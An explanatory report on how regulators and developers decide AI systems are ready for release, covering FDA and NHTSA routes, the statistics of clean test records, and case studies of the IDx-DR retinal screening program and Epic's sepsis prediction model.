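# How regulated industries decide that an AI system is ready for release, and what carries over to frontier models

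## What it means for an AI system to be ready for release

An AI system is ready for release when whoever has the authority to decide judges it good enough to use on the public. AI systems now read medical scans, drive taxis, score loan applications and pick faces out of crowds for the police. Medicine, road transport, finance and policing had ways of deciding whether new drugs, cars and software were ready for use long before they adopted AI, and they have mostly adapted those methods to it. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, face the same decision with fewer settled rules.

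Someone always has to decide that a system is good enough to release. Industries differ in who decides, what evidence they need, and what happens if they are wrong. In the US, a pacemaker manufacturer needs a federal agency's approval before it can sell a device, while a carmaker certifies its own cars and is held responsible afterwards if it was wrong.

### Approval, self-certification and what comes after

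The pacemaker is subject to pre-market approval, which means that a public authority must approve the product, based on submitted evidence, before it is sold or used. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the maker of a device that sustains life, or that carries an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, may not market it until the agency finds enough "valid scientific evidence" that it is safe and effective. The application must include laboratory studies and clinical results, including device failures and patients' complaints. PMA is the FDA's name for its strictest route for devices, but "pre-market approval" can also mean any rule that requires an authority's approval first, such as the one for new types of car in Britain. *Vehicle Type Approval*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, defines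 that process as a government body confirming, before a new type goes on the market, that production samples will meet specified performance standards.

The same car needs no such confirmation in the United States, which relies on self-certification by the manufacturer and checks by the regulator afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not certify vehicles itself. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying that a vehicle complies with the federal safety standards. NHTSA's compliance office then checks a sample of new vehicles. Each year it buys them from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 description of the office. A failed test starts an investigation, during which the manufacturer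 may examine the failed vehicle and question the laboratory's staff. The investigation can end in a recall or legal action.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls this system "trust-but verify" and argues that the prospect of a random test pushes makers to build in a margin above the standard. The council is an interested party, though NHTSA claims much the same effect for its tests. The system's weakness is that a maker can certify only what the standards cover, such as brakes, lamps and tyres. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the first federal standards for how competently an automated vehicle drives were still only planned when the government published its strategy in September 2026. Until they exist, a company has no federal standard of driving to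 certify against, but it must still remedy defects, whether or not a standard covers the faulty part.

Approval and self-certification both concern the moment of release. In a staged rollout, the product is released in steps, each with more users or less supervision, and must meet a condition before moving to the next. App developers do this routinely. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes how developers can send an update to a randomly chosen percentage of users and then raise the percentage manually. The developer chooses the condition for each step, though in a regulated industry the authority may set it instead.

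Field monitoring means collecting evidence on performance and harm after release. Google recommends its simplest form, which is to watch crash reports and user feedback closely during a rollout. This is easy for apps because crashes are obvious. A wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed, so a hospital that wants to count such errors has to check for them.

If monitoring finds a problem, the remaining option is a recall, in which a released product is corrected or withdrawn, either by the maker's choice or on an authority's order. If the buckles on a child's car seat jam and the maker posts new ones to the owners, that is a recall, even though the seats never leave their homes. In the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a "correction" can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label, made wherever the device is. Almost all recalls of medical devices are voluntary. If a firm will not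 act and there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the FDA can order the firm to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and can later extend the order to a recall.

Developers usually correct software with an update, which can reach every copy in a few hours. They can also halt a release partway through, but this does not recall the copies already installed. On Google's store, users who have already received the new version keep it until a corrected one arrives.

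### What counts as good enough

A readiness threshold is the condition a system must meet before it is used at a given scale. The simplest kind is a fixed score, though a threshold need not be a number. NHTSA (2020) describes the federal vehicle standards as a minimum "threshold of performance". For example, a car must stop within a prescribed distance. The manufacturer and the regulator can run the same test and expect the same result. But somebody has to choose the number, and for a new technology there may be no good reason to prefer 90% to 95%.

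Instead of measuring a system against a score, testers can compare it with an earlier product or a human doing the same job. Many US medical devices reach the market without full approval because their makers show them to be "substantially equivalent" to a device that the FDA has already cleared. The new device then only has to be as good as the earlier one. When the comparison is with a human, the choice of human matters a lot. A driving system that beats the average driver may still be worse than a sober driver who is paying attention, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

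A third kind of threshold is a required process, which may not set any level of performance. The developer must have taken certain steps, such as having people who did not build the system criticise it and then acting on what they find. Bank supervisors rely heavily on this kind of threshold. A poor system can still pass a good process, though someone is more likely to notice its faults during it.

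Other tests are legal. British courts, for example, apply a proportionality test when the police use a technology that intrudes on people's privacy. They ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the technology serves it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the police have struck a fair balance. No accuracy figure settles these questions. A face recognition system that never made a mistake could still fail the test if the police scanned a whole city with it to find one shoplifter. Rules often combine legal tests with other kinds. US carmakers must certify that their cars meet fixed scores, but the requirement to use "reasonable care" in certifying is a legal test.

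Any release threshold applies to a product's intended use, meaning its stated task, users and setting. For example, dermatologists might use a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs to examine patients referred by family doctors, or anyone might use it at home on a phone. The code is the same in both settings, but the photographs taken at home are worse, and cancer is much rarer among the people in them.

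Testers describe a system that sorts cases into yes and no with two numbers: sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it clears. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a system set to flag more readily catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The chance that a flagged person has the condition also depends on how common the condition is. *The First Positive* works through an extreme example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test finds every true case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of the people it flags have the condition. In a population of 13 million, it would flag all 52 true cases and about 1,000 healthy people. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces the share only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.5%.

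### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Whoever decides whether to release an AI system can err by releasing one that harms people or by withholding one that would have helped them. People harmed by a released system can often be identified and counted, but usually nobody can identify those who were harmed because a system was withheld. The decision-maker is therefore likely to hear much more about the first kind of error, even when the second does more harm.

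Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for weighing the risk of releasing an unsafe system against the risk of needlessly delaying a safe one. (Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.) If the first mistake is *L* times as bad as the second, release is the better choice when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1/*L*. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should therefore want those odds to be no higher than 1 to 100. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that an AI model is unsafe, where an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time. Lowering the odds to 1 to 100 then takes 915 test prompts without a harmful answer. It takes 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

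The formula does not supply *L*, which is a judgement about values as much as facts. *L* depends partly on the care patients would get without the system. Delaying release does little harm where the existing service is good, but a great deal where patients would otherwise see no doctor.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers often report that a system completed its trials without a failure. The rule of three gives a limit on how high the failure rate could still be. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

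If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls as *p* rises, so we look for the value of *p* that makes it 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, *p* is about 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so.

For *n* = 100, the bound is 3% (2.95% by the exact formula), so a system that fails once in every 33 uses could have produced that clean record with a little luck. For *n* = 10,000, the bound is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record, and the actual rate may be far lower. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major blood vessel injuries resulting in the loss of a limb or a life. The bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

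Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures. The expected number is the failure rate times the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out for language models. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 failures daily. Tests of ordinary size can also miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

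However, it would be a mistake to treat the bound as the likely rate in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in decisions, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. If each of a system's ten parts has passed its own 100 trials without a failure, adding up the ten bounds of 3% gives 30%. But the chance of ten clean records together depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, and the proper 95% bound on that sum is still about 3%. A regulator who used the 30% figure might well withhold a useful system.

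The rule can also make a system look safer than it is, because it assumes independent trials, and trials are often near copies of one another. A hundred drives down the same road on the same dry afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Test prompts for AI models have this problem because writers tend to produce them from templates. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family are even mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound then rises from roughly 0.6% to roughly 2%.

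The failure rate must also stay constant from trial to trial, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule states. A software update breaks this condition, so strictly the count goes back to zero unless the developer can show that the update made no difference to the failures in question. Developers also tend to test, fix what they find and test again until they are satisfied, whereas the rule assumes a fixed number of trials. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method suited to this practice. It bounds the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop.

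More testing can't make up for tests that are unlike real use. Kaur shows that a clean test record puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless there is some reason to think the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Some of that gap is deliberate, since the test prompts imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. When a product has a stated intended use, testers at least know which conditions to reproduce.

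A general-purpose model has no single intended use. One person may use the same model to write software, ask about a rash and search the internet. Li and colleagues note that systems this flexible can fail in many ways, and that it may be impossible to anticipate them all before release.

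## How the IDx-DR eye-disease test won approval before sale

On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and determines whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. It was the first diagnostic AI that the agency had allowed to give a result without a clinician reading the image. IDx, the Iowa company that made the program, needed the authorisation before it could sell it. Both the company's trial and the FDA's reasoning are public.

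Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the US lose vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the main evidence for IDx-DR. Treatment works best when doctors catch the disease early, but about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to the FDA announcement in Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018). IDx wanted to put the test in the family doctor's office, where these patients already go.

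Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to a server. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. If they are, separate detectors look for signs of the disease, such as tiny haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their findings into a single answer. The doctor receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

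### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Class I is for the lowest-risk devices, such as eye charts, Class II is for moderate-risk devices, including most AI devices, and Class III is for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers. (The FDA does not review some health software, because Congress has excluded it from the legal definition of a device.) The class largely determines which route a device takes to market.

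| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker must show | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | The probable benefits outweigh the probable risks | 40 |
| PMA | Class III | Valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective | 21 |

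The counts come from Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. They total 1,614 devices, 163 more than a year earlier, and 1,230 of them are in radiology. The true total is probably higher, since the FDA does not consider its list exhaustive. None of the 1,614 uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should regulate devices that do.

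IDx-DR could not use the 510(k) route because no earlier device did the same job. It could use the De Novo route only if its risk was moderate at most, and the FDA judged that it was, for reasons given in the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The camera itself is almost harmless. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case is more serious because it delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later test may still find it.

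IDx filed its request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA answered in three months. The FDA had designated IDx-DR a "breakthrough" device, so its staff worked closely with the company to speed up the gathering of evidence and the review. They had also commented on the design of the trial before it began.

A De Novo decision also creates a legal category for later products of the same kind, and the FDA sets requirements, called special controls, for that category. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 21* list the requirements for retinal software. Makers must test the software on patients under the conditions in which clinics will use it. They must also train its operators and warn doctors not to use it to look for other diseases.

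### The trial in ten primary care clinics

IDx paid for the trial, and the paper's lead author, Michael Abràmoff, was the company's founder and president, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018), so the precautions against bias matter. IDx had no access to the software or the results during the trial. An outside firm locked the software beforehand, maintained it, and kept the images and results until the data were final.

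Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics around the US enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the photographs for IDx-DR after only four hours of training. An ordinary clinic would have the same kind of staff, so the trial was a fair test of the intended use.

A certified specialist then took a second set of photographs of each participant's eyes with a different camera. At the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded eye images for many of the major diabetes trials, three expert readers graded each set by majority vote without knowing IDx-DR's result. Their images covered more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's and showed it in three dimensions. Participants also had a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. The readers' grades counted as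 the correct answers (the reference standard), so IDx-DR could be marked wrong for missing disease outside the area its own images covered.

Midway through the trial, its statistician began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to have enough diseased eyes to measure sensitivity. These patients made up 319 of the 819 participants with complete results. Because recruiting them could have distorted the specificity figure, the protocol included a correction.

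The trial's targets were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which IDx had discussed with the FDA in advance. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). After statistical adjustment, the published figures were 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

The formal test was easier to pass than the targets suggest, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, which is well above 75%, but the true sensitivity could still have been below the 85% target. Showing with the same confidence that sensitivity exceeded 85% would have required nearly 900 people with the disease, if the estimate had stayed at 87.2%. The specificity result was stronger, since its whole interval (88.3% to 92.7%) was above the target.

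Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the targets to the number of patients they expected to enrol and to regulatory requirements. They also compare the result with three earlier studies, in which eye doctors who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. This suggests that 85% was a demanding target, although those doctors saw different patients and the trial did not test IDx-DR against any doctor.

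A test can look more accurate than it is if the calculation leaves out difficult patients for whom the test gave no answer. IDx-DR gave an answer for 96.1% of the 852 participants whom the Wisconsin readers had graded. It could not read the images of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. If clinics refer every patient whose images are unreadable, as the FDA's label advises when a repeat test is not possible, those ten are caught and the raw sensitivity is 88% (183 of 208). If clinics send these patients home, it falls to 83%, below the target.

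Another 40 participants had no complete grade from Wisconsin. The researchers calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed the formal test but missed the 85% target.

An almost identical version of the program had scored 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. The researchers attribute the ten-point drop partly to less skilled photographers and partly to the stricter reference standard. A regulator relying on the laboratory score would have expected IDx-DR to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed about 13 in clinics.

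### What the results mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose clinics test 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At its published accuracy, IDx-DR would find 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also wrongly flag about 84 of the other 900. About half (51%) of the 171 positive results would be correct, compared with 73% in the trial, where about 24% of the participants had the disease. Negative results would be much more reliable, with 816 of 829 (98.4%) correct.

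A patient with a false alarm makes a trip to an eye specialist, while the 13 patients whose disease was missed are told they can wait a year. The FDA's argument that a later test will catch them works only because the disease changes, since repeated tests of the same eye are not independent. In a separate study, IDx tested 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time, so a patient whom IDx-DR misses today would probably be missed again tomorrow. But a missed case should become easier to detect as it gets worse, because in the trial IDx-DR flagged every participant whose retinopathy had reached level 43 on the grading scale, somewhat above the 35 where "more than mild" starts. The evidence is weaker for swelling at the centre of the retina, where IDx-DR missed three of the 19 participants whose scans showed it.

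Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye exam. If only half of the 100 people with the disease saw an eye doctor in a given year, even perfect doctors would find only 50 cases. IDx-DR would find 87 if all 100 took the test, but this would help only those who then went to a specialist. The trial did not track whether patients went, or whether anyone kept their sight as a result. For the effect on sight, the FDA relied on existing evidence that early treatment works.

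### How later products enter through 510(k)

Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, makers of similar software could use it as a predicate, the earlier device to which a 510(k) applicant claims equivalence. The FDA cleared a rival program, EyeArt, in 2020. It cleared another, AEYE-DS, in November 2022, less than seven months after the maker applied, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, used the same route for new versions of its own program.

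A 510(k) applicant generally does not have to run a clinical trial, and many makers of AI devices have not reported one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these records, 505 (56%) included a clinical study, 218 included a statement that there had been none, and 180 included neither. Only 53 of the 505 studies were described as prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients and then tested the device on them, as IDx did. Another 193 used existing data, and the rest had no stated design.

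*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports similar results for 691 devices that reached the market by 2023. Fewer than half of their summaries gave a sample size, and 4.5% described the demographics of the people studied. Clinical evidence may matter for safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher recall rate among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%).

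Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials that measured what happened to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions, and found them for only three devices. The search for registered trials followed links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed any trials not linked there. The standard is also high, and IDx-DR's trial would not have met it because it measured agreement with expert readers.

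Critics of the 510(k) route object to its chains of equivalence claims as well as to missing trials. A device can claim equivalence to a predicate that itself claimed equivalence to something older, and after several steps the newest product may have little in common with the original. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls this "predicate creep" and traces an example in diagnostic software. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tested for illegal drugs. That kit became the predicate for a program that helped diagnose autoimmune diseases, cleared in 2005. The program then became the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a cancer began. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

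Accuracy could drift in the same way even if the task stayed the same. A trial with about 200 diseased patients cannot reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 87% from one of 83%. If each new retinal program were two points worse than its predicate and nobody noticed, the fifth successor to IDx-DR would find 77% of cases, and IDx's 2017 trial would be weak evidence of its accuracy. Faults can also pass down the chain. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has been recalled. It also notes that scholars disagree about whether such problems undermine the whole route or only its use for high-risk and complex devices.

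This criticism is weaker for retinal software because the special controls require every maker to supply its own clinical data, including sensitivity and specificity, however close its product is to IDx-DR. Makers have run new trials rather than relying on equivalence alone. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the product's maker. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight primary care clinics when it moved its own program to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina.

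However, the regulation requires makers to measure sensitivity but sets no minimum, so the 85% target from IDx's trial does not bind other makers, and FDA reviewers have to prevent the standard from drifting case by case. The special controls also cover only this one category. In the records they examined, Windecker and colleagues found that many other AI devices had reached the market without any reported clinical study. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA's general defence that every device on the list has had "a focused review" of its safety and effectiveness. Reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, so some of the missing evidence may exist, but a hospital choosing between products has only the summaries.

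### Changing the software after authorisation

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission, but AI developers expect to keep retraining and improving their models. The FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in June 2021 after a 181-day review, according to the 510k Database, an independent site that republishes FDA records. The review of version 2.3, which followed a year later, took 269 days.

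A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission in advance for changes to a device. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what the agency's reviewers expect. A plan has three parts, which the maker submits together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes them in detail.

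The maker begins by listing the changes it intends to make. It must describe each change specifically enough to be checked, and state whether updates will be automatic and whether every site will get the same version. For example, the maker of a retinal program might plan to accept photographs from additional cameras that meet a stated minimum quality.

For each change, the maker then writes a test protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. In the camera example, the maker might promise to collect photographs from several clinics and keep the test images separate from the training images. It might require a sensitivity of at least 85% on the new camera and no loss of performance on the old one. The protocol also has to explain how the maker will monitor the update and when it will return to the previous version.

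The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then in combination. A new camera might work less well for patients with cataracts, for instance, and a second planned change might make that worse. The maker has to show how its tests would reveal such a problem.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the plan becomes part of the authorised device. Before making a later change, the maker checks whether the change is on the list and whether the protocol has been followed exactly. If so, the maker records the evidence in its own files and releases the update without a new submission. This combines pre-market approval with self-certification, because the FDA approves the test in advance and the maker decides whether the new version has passed.

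A change usually needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or if it fails the agreed tests. In the camera example, a sensitivity of 84% would fail, however useful the new camera might be. Most changes to the plan itself also have to go back to the FDA. A maker that departs from its plan without permission risks breaking federal law.

A plan also cannot extend a device to a new intended use. In one example from the guidance, the maker of a program that assesses skin lesions may add support for new smartphones with good enough cameras, but needs a new submission to add thermal imaging or to offer the program directly to patients. In another, the maker of a patient monitor may retrain it to give fewer false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. By the same logic, a plan written for diabetic retinopathy could not cover adding glaucoma detection to a retinal program.

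The guidance also limits how updates can affect later claims of equivalence. A rival that names a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

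## The Epic sepsis model and monitoring after release in hospitals

IDx needed FDA authorisation before any clinic could use its eye test. Epic Systems' sepsis model, a far more widely used medical AI that warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, reached hundreds of US hospitals without FDA authorisation. Epic sells the electronic records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

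Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are also common in other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

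Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it used data already in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. The model came with Epic's records software, so hospitals could adopt it without buying a separate product. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

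### The exemption for decision support software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the CITI Program outline four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out programs like IDx-DR. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than make it, and the professional must be able to check the reasons for its advice.

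Epic's model probably did not meet the last condition. Epic said hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, but a nurse responding to an alert has little time to work through the formula.

The FDA published final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, four years after Epic released the model. By then, hospitals had been relying on the model for years. The guidance, which was not legally binding, classed software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm.

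The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Lawyers and insurers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the revision a helpful clarification that leaves many existing policies in place, while Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says it "significantly relaxes" the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual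 for changes of this size. The revision probably matters less for sepsis alarms than for other software because, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes, time-critical use can still bring a product under FDA oversight.

### What Michigan found when it checked the model

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%), according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research.

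The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

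The researchers stressed that cases the model caught and clinicians missed made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two figures appear to describe the same patients, since 183 is about 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Finding these patients earlier could be worth a lot of extra work, but only if staff keep responding to alerts that are usually false.

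Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. The researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. A later Michigan study used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found that the model was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

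Differences in patients may also explain some of the gap. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente warned that a model may work in one hospital or period but not in another.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold and had not done the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity, which was already only 33%. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the gap in AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

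### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes it had used to define sepsis with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set the threshold in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's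 setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

The new version also cannot reliably score patients in their first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition in that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%, though doctors may have recognised many of these patients without the model.

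Other tests show how much the result depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version without showing staff its scores for 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They counted 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals. The overall AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. However, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most were easy to recognise as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

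Most studies judge the model once per patient, but staff have to deal with its alerts hour by hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model both per patient and per prediction for 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals, using the version that Epic supplies before local retraining. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Per-patient evaluation gives better results partly because it ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis.

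Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

It is still unclear whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the original version. But that study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. If staff became better at spotting mild sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even without any improvement in treatment.

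In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. No regulator had reviewed the original before release, and each hospital decided when to replace it.

### A sepsis tool that the FDA did authorise

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through the De Novo route that IDx had used. The software combines 22 measurements, including blood markers of inflammation, and places a patient in one of four risk groups. It is intended only for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, which is a narrower use than that of Epic's model.

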